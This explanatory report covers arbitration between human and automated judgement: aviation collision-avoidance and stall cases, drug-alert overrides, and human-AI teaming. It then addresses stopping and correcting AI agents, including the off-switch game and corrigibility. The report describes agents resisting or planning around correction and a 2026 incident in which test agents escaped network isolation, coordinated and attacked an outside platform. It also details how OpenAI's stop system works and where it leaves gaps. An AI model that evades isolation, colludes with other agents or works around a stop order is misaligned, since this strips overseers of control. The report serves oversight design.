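Airborne collision avoidance is a good test of the rule because crews sometimes receive opposite orders from a machine and a person. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If one comes too close, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The pilots normally carry out the order themselves. TCAS gives only vertical orders because its horizontal measurements are too noisy.

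*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that TCAS first projects a climb and a descent and picks whichever leaves more vertical distance from the other aircraft. TCAS then picks the mildest order in that direction that still gives the required separation. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) lists 1,500 ft per minute as the rate for a standard climb or descent and 2,500 ft per minute for a stronger version.

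Each projection assumes that the pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g. This delay is much shorter than the 12.5 seconds in the FAA's sequence for avoiding another aircraft by eye, because TCAS recognises the threat and chooses the manoeuvre. But the order is reliable only if the pilot follows it as assumed.

### Two Japan Airlines jets, 31 January 2001

A Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing out of Tokyo when its path crossed that of a DC-10 from the same airline. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the instruction to the 747. TCAS then ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew obeyed TCAS and the 747's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

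A Japan Airlines 747 and DC-10 missed each other by about 135 metres in 2001, according to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* (2022), an entry in the aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary. The planes avoided a collision because the 747's crew saw the other aircraft and took violent avoiding action, which injured 100 people on board. The crew had been wrong to follow the controller instead of TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system, but a few seconds later they were right to act on what they saw.

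In June 2001, investigators asked the government to study how pilots react to collision warnings, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). In their final report, they blamed both the controllers' mix-up of flight numbers and the pilots' choice. They also recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for air transport, give TCAS orders priority over controllers' instructions, according to Aviation Safety Network. The report came out in July 2002, after the same conflict had led to 71 deaths.

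### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 ft over southern Germany at night. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The times below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account.

| Seconds from the first TCAS orders | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 before | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
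| 7 before | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 ft |
| 0 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
| 2 | The Boeing's crew switch off the autopilot and begin to descend |
| 3 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
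| 7 | The controller repeats the instruction, then gives the Boeing's position as ahead to the right. It is on the left |
| 14 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 23 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 28 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 36 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

Either order would probably have separated the aircraft if only one source had been giving orders. Suppose the Tupolev had stayed level and the Boeing had flown its first order exactly as TCAS assumes. The Boeing would have waited 5 seconds, taken about 3 more to reach 25 ft per second, and then held that rate:

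39 ft + 25 ft per second × 28 s ≈ 740 ft

The controller's plan would have worked too, since the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 ft before the impact, and the Boeing would have passed above it by staying level. The planes collided because they followed different plans, each reasonable on its own. Similarly, averaging two good steering angles can send a car into an obstacle.

This changes what p means, because once the other crew is following its half of a coordinated pair of orders, a pilot who does the opposite of their own order is almost certain to be wrong, even if the manoeuvre would be sensible on its own. Much of the value of a fixed priority comes from making the other crew's behaviour predictable.

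Always obeying TCAS is better than always obeying the controller because TCAS reaches both crews at once and uses the altitude that the other aircraft transmits, while a controller speaks to one crew at a time and may be overloaded. Both rules are equally predictable. The Zurich controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning and his direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict more than two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him eleven times.

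The Tupolev's crew had reasons to follow the controller instead of TCAS. The controller's order came first, the controller repeated it urgently, and the crew had begun to descend when TCAS contradicted it. BFU also named the rules as a cause, because the instructions from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The case supports trusting TCAS less strongly than people often suggest. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS promptly and died. TCAS can reverse an instruction that is failing, but it kept instructing the Boeing to descend while the Tupolev was also descending. A system that relies on crews complying also needs to recover when they don't, and version 7.1 later improved the reversal logic for encounters of this kind.

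### The rule today and how pilots follow it

ICAO changed its rules in November 2003. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, says pilots must now follow the order immediately, even against a controller's instruction. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, adds that they must tell the controller if the order takes them away from their clearance. US rules leave crews some discretion, for instance when obeying would endanger their aircraft or when they can definitely see the other aircraft.

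Actual behaviour is much looser. The most detailed public figures are from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, where Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined 1,176 orders in radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered twelve months and more than nine million flight hours. They scored each response in two ways:

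| Score | 8 seconds after the order | 12 seconds after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, strict method (A) | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Followed, lenient method (B) | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak, method B | 31.4% | 28.4% |

The strict method counts a pilot as complying only if the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. The lenient method also counts a pilot who needs a large change in vertical speed and is still making it. The difference matters most when an aircraft descending at 1,500 ft per minute gets an order to climb. A pilot who responds exactly as TCAS assumes keeps descending for five seconds and takes three more to stop the descent. After those eight seconds the aircraft is only about level, so the strict method would count the response as a failure.

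The choice of method also affects how many pilots seem to go against the automated orders. IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, highlighted the strict method's finding that 34% of crews manoeuvred in the opposite direction, but Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that this method over-counts such cases. With the lenient method, around 5% of responses to climb and descend orders were opposite. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) gives an older figure of 23%, with another 64% moving the right way but too slowly or gently. Some of the 23% may have been flying under visual rules.

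Most failures to comply are probably not disagreements. By the lenient count, 86.4% of crews were at least moving as ordered at eight seconds. But compliance was still poor where it matters most. Full compliance with orders to climb or descend did not exceed 33% by either method at any time checked, and pilots mishandled more than half of the orders that reversed or strengthened an earlier one. Airline crews did better than cargo, business and military crews.

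Newer compliance figures are not yet public. IATA's *Safety report executive summary and safety overview 2025* says the association has built the lenient method into a data-sharing scheme for airlines, but it gives no compliance rates. It reports three mid-air collisions from 2016 to 2025, with 69 deaths. Collisions can stay rare despite poor compliance because most aircraft that trigger an order would have missed each other anyway. In 84% of the European encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an order, so no second crew was manoeuvring against it.

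One response is to give the pilot less to do. Airbus offers one function that helps crews follow an order using the autopilot or the guidance on their displays, and another that reduces unnecessary orders in crowded airspace. Fewer unnecessary orders should also make pilots more willing to believe the orders they receive.

### Colgan Air flight 3407

In TCAS conflicts, the pilot usually chooses between the machine's instruction and an air traffic controller's. On 12 February 2009, however, a pilot physically overpowered a machine that was right. A Colgan Air Bombardier Q400 turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot, and neither pilot noticed that it was getting too slow. The stick shaker went off to warn of an approaching stall, and the autopilot disconnected.

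The captain should have lowered the nose and added full power. He added some power but pulled back on the control column, and the wing stalled. The Q400 has a stick pusher, a device that pushes the column forward when the wing is about to stall or has stalled. It activated three times, and each time he pulled against it. The aircraft fell onto a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground.

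The NTSB gave the captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker as the probable cause. The aircraft still had some margin above the stall when the warning began, so his pull created the emergency that the pusher then activated to correct. The investigators thought it unlikely that he had mistaken the event for an ice-related tail stall, for which pilots are taught to pull. They found his reaction consistent with startle and confusion. He had never practised with the pusher in a simulator.

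In the cost rule, H here is a stall close to the ground and M is usually some lost height, so the threshold is high and a startled pilot falls well below it. That supports making the pusher harder to overpower. But M can also be large, because a pusher acting on a false reading just after take-off could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. Repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by one bad sensor, have contributed to crashes. A single threshold for all heights and sensor states would therefore be wrong in one of these cases.

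### Drug alerts

Hospitals provide far more conflicts to study. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn of an allergy, an interaction or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can usually dismiss the warning with a click or a short reason. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of such warnings in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found override rates of 49% to 96%.

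Override rates alone do not show whether the human or the system was right. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) had reviewers judge whether a sample of overrides was appropriate. Doctors had dismissed 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts, and the reviewers judged an average of 53% of the sampled overrides appropriate. That share ranged from 92% for allergy warnings to 12% for warnings about kidney function.

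Treating those shares as rough values of p gives different rules for different alerts. With equal costs, the doctor should prevail on allergies and the software on kidney doses. If wrongly following the doctor costs nine times as much as wrongly following the software, the allergy overrides only just pass the threshold of 0.9. For kidney doses the doctor should prevail only if wrongly obeying the alert is more than seven times as costly as wrongly ignoring it:

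(1 − 0.12) ÷ 0.12 ≈ 7.3

A hospital could therefore let doctors dismiss most allergy alerts freely but require a second opinion, perhaps from a pharmacist, before anyone dismisses a kidney alert. It should also fix the allergy alerts, because people who keep seeing warnings that are nearly always wrong learn to click through other warnings too.

Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) also measured harm in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*. Reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers' opinions were therefore related to harm, although they are not a direct measure of it.

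### Humans combined with AI

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone studied a broader question in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Combinations did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

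The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination tended to beat both. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make things worse. Two of the experiments they discuss show this through the overrides:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

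If the AI was equally accurate in both conditions, then for every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they corrected 17 more answers than they made wrong. People who are good at a task seem to be better at telling when the machine is wrong.

These experiments tested an earlier generation of systems, many of them simple classifiers. Later studies used language models, and their results were mostly more favourable to the AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with ordinary reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the second group, so the doctors who could consult it had access to better answers but often did not use them.

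A 2025 trial by many of the same researchers, on treatment decisions, was more encouraging. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it, and about as well as the model alone. The doctors using it no longer did worse than the model, but the trial gives no evidence that they added anything on those tasks. GPT-4 is also an old model by now.

Dividing the work between people and software can help more than giving one person a veto over everything. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening covered more than 100,000 women. For about half of them, software sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these scans, and two read the riskiest. Results published in 2025 showed that this approach found 29% more cancers than the usual two readers, with 44% fewer readings. The trial did not test the software alone, so it does not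 show whether the decisions left to radiologists were better than the software's would have been.

### Why a log of overrides gives the wrong p

It is tempting to estimate p by collecting recorded overrides and counting how many were right. The count can be badly off in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people privately disagree with a machine 100 times and are right in 40 of them. They act on 30 of the 40 correct objections and on 30 of the 60 mistaken ones:

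true p = 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4

p in the override log = 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5

The log omits objections that people kept to themselves. If three of the mistaken overrides end in accidents and investigators study only those, their estimate of p will be zero because every override in the sample was mistaken. Colgan 3407 and Überlingen come from such accident files, so they show how an override can be fatal but can't be used to estimate how often overrides are wrong.

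Reviewers also can't observe what would have happened if the other choice had been made. If a pilot ignores an order to climb and no collision follows, the pilot may have been right, or the aircraft may have been going to miss each other anyway. Researchers call a related difficulty the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcome they see. Reviewers can use their judgement to estimate the missing outcome, but those who know how the case ended tend to judge the decision by its result.

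The arbitration rule also affects the measured value of p. People probably save overrides for cases where they feel sure if each one takes hard physical effort or a written reason, and p may then rise. Tired doctors dismiss alerts without reading them when one click is enough. A value of p measured under one rule can therefore mislead a designer who is about to introduce another.

A first step towards better data would be to record what the person and the machine each intended before either saw the other's choice, including when they agreed. This is easy for a doctor making a diagnosis but hard for a pilot with seconds to act. For aircraft, investigators can instead replay recorded encounters in simulation, once with the system's order followed and once with the pilot's actual manoeuvre. Michalski and Drozdowski did a partial version of this by comparing how far apart aircraft passed. Separation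 was better when crews had followed the order, but there were few dangerous cases, and the other aircraft's manoeuvres also affected the distance. They point out that onboard recorders would give better data than radar, though most of that data is unavailable for commercial and legal reasons.

Where mistakes are minor and reversible, randomly choosing which input prevails in a small share of conflicts would give the cleanest estimate of p. Hospitals can do something similar by running a new alert silently for some patients and comparing the results. Nobody could ethically do this with two airliners on a collision course, so estimates of p for conflicts with the most serious consequences will have to come from simulation and incidents that ended well.

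## What stopping or correcting an AI agent has to achieve

An AI agent consists of a model, which writes the next step of a task, and a program called a harness, which carries out that step using files, accounts and software tools. The harness returns the result to the model, which writes another step, and this repeats until the task is finished. Since this is a feedback loop, most of the terms for autopilots also apply to agents. The task goal is the setpoint, a correction during the task is an override, and switching the agent off is a disengagement.

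Suppose a company tells an agent to delete duplicate customer records and email the affected customers. An employee notices that the agent has treated a father and son with the same name as one customer, and restores the son's record. If the goal is still "no duplicates", the agent may delete the record again on its next pass, much as an autopilot returns to its old altitude when the pilot lets go of the controls. The employee also has to change the goal, for instance by adding that people with different birth dates are different customers. Unlike a controller with integral action, the agent doesn't automatically oppose the correction more strongly over time. But if the employee only locks the record, the agent may treat the lock as an obstacle and look for another way to delete the record.

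### Where the comparison with an autopilot fails

An autopilot detects a pilot's push on the controls only as a growing error, whereas an AI agent can model the person correcting it. This helps if someone restores one record and the agent infers that it should keep the records of other fathers and sons too. But the agent can also predict a correction and plan around it.

An agent's actions are also mostly discrete, so averaging the operator's input with the agent's rarely makes sense. There is no useful midpoint between deleting a record and keeping it, for example. A pilot can usually reverse a small movement of the elevator, but nobody can recall an email once a customer has read it. The operator has to stop or correct an irreversible action before it takes effect.

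The third difference is that an agent's work can continue after the agent is stopped. By the time someone intervenes, it may have started programs, scheduled messages and passed parts of the task to other agents. Disconnecting the autopilots at Nagoya left the stabiliser in the dangerous position they had set, but switching off an agent can leave behind processes that are still making changes.

### The off-switch game

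*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when an agent has a reason to let a person switch it off. The paper starts from an argument that many AI researchers had made informally: a robot can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, so staying on helps with almost any task, even if nobody programmed the robot to preserve itself.

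In the game, the robot tries to produce as much value as possible for the human but is uncertain what the human values. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Being off has a value of zero.

Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3 (these numbers are invented). The human knows which value is correct.

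acting without asking: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

switching itself off: 0

waiting for a perfect judge: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better by 6, the harm that the human's veto prevents (0.3 × 20). The robot therefore gains by leaving its off switch alone, even without a separate instruction to respect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could prove either good or bad.

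The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information about the action. If people pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

Real judges make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, for good and bad actions alike, then:

value of waiting = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−20) = 7 − 13e

This exceeds 1, the value of acting without asking, if e is below 6/13, or about 46%. The judge doesn't have to be very accurate, because bad actions do twice as much harm as good ones do good. The threshold from the previous section gives the same answer. Wrongly following a veto loses 10 and wrongly ignoring one loses 20, so vetoes should prevail if more than a third of them are right, and at an error rate of 6/13 exactly a third are.

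### Late vetoes and overconfident agents

The robot in the game waits for as long as the human needs. A company may not accept that, and may let its agent go ahead if nobody objects within a set time. Suppose the judge is otherwise perfect, but a share L of the needed vetoes comes too late:

value of waiting = 7 − 0.3 × L × 20 = 7 − 6L

If every needed veto is late, L is 1 and the value falls to 1, the same as with no supervision at all. Lateness alone cannot make it worse than that, unless the delay itself is costly. Combined with mistakes, it can:

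value of waiting = 7 − 13e − 6 × (1 − e) × L

When half of the needed vetoes come too late, the supervisor's error rate has to stay below 30%, instead of 46%, for supervision to be worthwhile. A slow supervisor still blocks good actions by mistake but stops fewer bad ones.

The agent's confidence matters just as much. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that the action is good with probability 0.99, and the judge errs 5% of the time. The agent then calculates:

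acting without asking: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7

waiting: 9.9 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 9.4

The agent acts, but with the true probability of 0.7, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 6.35. Because the agent relies on its own calculation, the human has no chance to veto the action in the case where a veto would be most valuable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

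gain from waiting = σ² × (sensitivity of the human's decision) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

The sensitivity measures how much more likely the human is to permit the action as the action's value rises. A correction is a decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is the value the human's judgement adds, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the expected loss if the same number of corrections were made at random. When the robot is confident, σ² is small, so even a fairly sensible human may not give it enough reason to wait. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because the task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge.

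Making every agent very uncertain would not solve the problem, because the agents would ask about everything and get little done. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for agents that can use hundreds of tools.

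The game also assumes that the robot's only aim is to benefit the human, and that it can learn what the human wants only from the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The game explains why a well-designed agent would accept a veto, but it does not show that an agent whose training produced some other aim would do so.

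### When obedience costs value

A veto is only one kind of order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step but may take a different action. The human knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't help them get it. The robot infers the human's preferences from the orders so far and takes the action that best fits those preferences.

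"Should Robots be Obedient?" studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and can disobey an order to better serve those preferences. The paper proves that, with a correct model of the human, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that follows every order. The two do equally well only if the human never makes a mistake. In simulations, the robot followed most orders at first, then fewer as it learned, until it complied only when the order was the best available. When the human made more mistakes, the robot's independence eventually helped more, but the robot took longer to learn from the orders.

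Milli and colleagues found that a robot disobeys more than it should when its model of the human leaves out something the human cares about, and that it can then do worse than a robot that obeys blindly. Suppose the agent cleaning the customer records accounts for speed and cost but not confidentiality. If an employee tells it to use the company's own slow server instead of a cheap outside service, the instruction will look like a mistake to the agent. Irrelevant extra considerations are much less harmful. They make the robot more obedient, and it still ends up outperforming one that obeys blindly.

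A robot can sometimes detect that its model of human preferences is incomplete. Many different preferences could explain a single order, so a robot that adopts the best-fitting explanation should nearly always agree with that order. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders while checking, for each one separately, whether it would have agreed. Frequent disagreement suggested that the model was missing something the human cared about, so the robot kept obeying. This version did better than the original when the model was missing something and just as well when it wasn't. Since any model of human preferences will be incomplete for now, Milli and colleagues recommend designing robots to err towards obedience.

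### The case for accepting correction regardless

In both papers, the robot complies because it calculates that complying is worthwhile. The argument for corrigibility is that an agent's acceptance of correction should not depend on this calculation. Nate Soares and three colleagues introduced the problem in 2015, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe corrigible agents as ones that allow people to switch them off. People most need to stop an agent when its judgement is faulty but, as the overconfident agent shows, an agent that uses that same judgement to decide whether to stop will sometimes wrongly refuse. Similarly, pilots must normally follow TCAS instructions at once, even if they believe the air traffic controller has a better plan.

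Corrigibility has proved hard to write into an agent's goals. Soares and colleagues tried adjusting the goals so that an agent would gain nothing by resisting a shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach achieved at best an agent that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to keep the switch working.

Self-driving cars should ignore the toddler, and also the child in Milli and colleagues' example who accidentally turns on manual mode. Critics can point to both cases, but a designer can handle them by deciding in advance whose orders count. This report therefore defines a stop order as an instruction from an authorised person or monitor, so the car doesn't have to judge whether a passenger is making a mistake.

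A second objection is that stopping can do harm. The game gives the off state a value of zero, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave a database unusable. If each stop did damage worth 5, waiting for a perfect judge would be worth 7 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 instead of 7. This is a stronger reason to design tasks with safe stopping points than to let the agent refuse to stop.

Accepting every authorised stop order is also a much smaller commitment than obeying every order. An agent could refuse to email customers something false and still stop when told to. Milli and colleagues' strongest results support disobedience when the agent knows a better action, but they are a much weaker argument for disobeying an order to do nothing while people check. Stopping then mainly causes a delay, which usually does much less harm than an agent that is wrong and keeps going.

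### What a stop order must reach

Even an agent that accepts every stop order may not stop everything it has started. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* warns that a convincing instruction to stop does little if the agent can still use its tools. In the customer-records example, a complete stop has to reach five things.

| Part | State when the order arrives | If the order misses it |
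|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model is writing the next step | The harness receives more commands |
| Running tools | A script is deleting records | The script runs to the end of its list |
| Queued actions | 400 emails are due to go out at 6 pm | Customers get them hours after the stop |
| Delegated agents | A second agent is checking addresses | It continues, and may start new work |
| Credentials | The agent's database login is valid for 12 hours | Any leftover process can still change records |

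Only the first of these depends on the model. The harness or the operating system has to end the script, and the email system has to cancel the messages. The system needs a record of which agent started which so that it can pass the order down to delegated agents. If an agent delegates work to another company's service, the order also has to reach that company.

Withdrawing credentials is the broadest measure, because it also blocks processes that nobody remembered to list. But if the agent uses an employee's login, cancelling it also locks out the employee, who may be the one trying to repair the damage. Security specialists interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* therefore recommend giving each agent a separate identity with permissions only for its task. One of them, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, also favours credentials that expire. These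 are a simple fallback because the agent eventually loses access even if nobody notices a problem, but an expiry time of several hours won't stop a script that finishes in a minute.

Cutting access abruptly can also leave a job half done. Suppose the script copies each customer's orders from a duplicate record to the one it is keeping, then deletes the duplicate. Stopping it between those steps leaves the orders in both places, or loses them if the script deletes first. Programmers can group such steps into a transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. Stopping may then take a second longer, but it leaves the database in a known state.

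The only convincing way to show that a stop works is to try it. In what Homeland Security Newswire calls a stand-down drill, the organisation orders an agent to stand down, then checks that the agent has lost its access to systems and is no longer doing anything. A good drill would interrupt the agent while a script is running and messages are queued, and check again after the messages were due to be sent.

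The drill should include agents working as a team. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got around their isolation from the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them then took part in the attack. A drill that stopped one agent at a time would not have shown whether the others would carry on its work.

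### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a central stop system for its research computers on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system connects every research job that uses a model, including training and evaluation runs with agents, and halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

It works like a permit office. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) lists the steps:

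1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the job is safe) and gives it an identification number.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if the answer is yes.
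4. When a person or an automatic monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as stopped, and the engines refuse the job's later requests.

The job's own code plays no part in the decision. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI chose this design because research code is scattered across teams and changes often, while all of it gets model output through a few central routes. The choice is sound because a bug in one team's program can't disable the stop. The stop also doesn't rely on the model's cooperation, so it would work on an agent that wasn't corrigible.

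If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it is running again. This is the fallback view applied to a computer cluster, and it suits research, where the harm from an interruption is lost time and money. It would be harder to justify for a model that a hospital or a power company relied on. Control Room does not cover the models that serve OpenAI's customers, which OpenAI has separate means of taking down.

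### What the 35 seconds leave out

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from caching. The engines handle so many requests that the system stores recent permissions for a short time, so a job may keep running on an old permission. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. For now, an agent that takes a step every five seconds could take up to seven more steps after the order.

In its summary, OpenAI counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene", but in its more exact statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, it counts from the moment Control Room receives the instruction. The figure therefore excludes the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do, which can be far longer. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September, before OpenAI announced the system,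 one research run continued for about two and a half hours after an alert because of confusion over whether it should have stopped.

The endpoint is also limited because a stopped job gets no more model output, but its code keeps running. In the customer records example, the model couldn't write another command after the stop, but the deletion script could finish and the emails could still go out unless something else stopped them. An agent working under a different identification number would presumably continue too. OpenAI has other safeguards against some of this, such as limits on internet access, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

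The design also works only if every engine makes the check. OpenAI continuously searches for unauthorised engines that skip it, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, and no figures for how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether staff use the stop readily or hesitate because it interrupts so much work.

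### Pause, stop, takeover, rollback and handback

Stopping an agent completely is often more than the situation requires. The employee who noticed the father and son wanted to save one record and let the rest of the job continue. Supervisors therefore need several distinct operations, each of which requires the system to keep something different.

| Operation | What it does | What the system has to keep |
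|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the work so that it can resume | The agent's plan and its place in the task |
| Stop | Ends the task and withdraws the agent's access | A record of everything done so far |
| Takeover | Lets a person do the work directly | The working environment, with the agent locked out |
| Rollback | Undoes what the agent has done | Earlier versions, or a way to compensate |
| Handback | Returns the work to the agent | A list of what the person changed, and the new goal |

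Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, separates temporary interventions from an emergency stop, which ends the process. In his example of a self-parking car, the driver only has to pause the car while a group of small children passes. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver can park by hand or tell the car to keep a greater distance this time. The last option leaves the automation in control and changes only the rule it applies. This is often the best way to correct an agent too, because the person doesn't have to finish the work.

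Herrmann thinks such interventions should be exceptions. If people have to keep making the same correction, the organisation should change the system. The Lion Air crew, who countered MCAS more than 20 times, are an extreme example of what happens when the system isn't changed.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified interruption and takeover as a recurring design pattern. They point out that the designer has to decide what happens to an action in progress as well as provide a button. The agent could abort at once or finish the current step. Aborting is better when the step itself is harmful, but finishing is better when stopping halfway would do more damage. A person pressing a button in a hurry can't be expected to know which applies, so the designer should decide this for each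 tool in advance.

Rollback, such as restoring deleted records from a copy, has no close counterpart in flying, because a pilot can't return an aircraft to where it was a minute ago. For some actions, it makes a late correction much less harmful, since M, the harm from wrongly following the machine, shrinks to the trouble of restoring the data. Other actions allow only compensation. A refund returns a customer's money, and a second email can correct the first, but the customer has still been misled for a while. An agent should therefore ask before taking actions that nobody can roll back, and it can take most others without waiting.

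Restoring a system from an earlier copy also erases what other people have done since. If employees entered 50 new orders while the agent was working, a simple rollback would delete them along with the agent's mistakes. The system needs a log of who made each change so that it can undo only the agent's changes.

Handback, when the agent resumes control, gets the least attention, although it can undo a successful correction. The agent's plan is still based on conditions before the takeover. If the employee has restored 30 records by hand, the agent's old list may still mark them for deletion. The agent should read the database again and receive the corrected goal before it takes another step. Bumpless transfer similarly updates a controller's state before it resumes control, but an agent also needs the reasons for the correction, or it may repeat the mistake on the next customer.

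People also have to know that control has returned to the automation. Herrmann wants a temporary intervention to end after a set time or event, so that nobody forgets to switch the automation back on, and he wants users to see clearly that it has resumed. For an agent that can delete things, this visibility is more important than the automatic return. An automatic return after ten minutes could surprise an employee who is still checking records, so for risky work, requiring someone to hand control back deliberately would be safer.

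### What the rules ask

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. The Act's original timetable applied this requirement to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

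A "safe state" requires more than an end to model output. An agent that halts with a customer database half deleted, or with emails still queued to go out, would hardly be in one. The article sets no time limit for the halt and does not list what the stop order must reach, so much depends on how regulators and standards bodies interpret it. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk class, including most of those that write software or tidy up records.

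Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to IT Brew, the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button".

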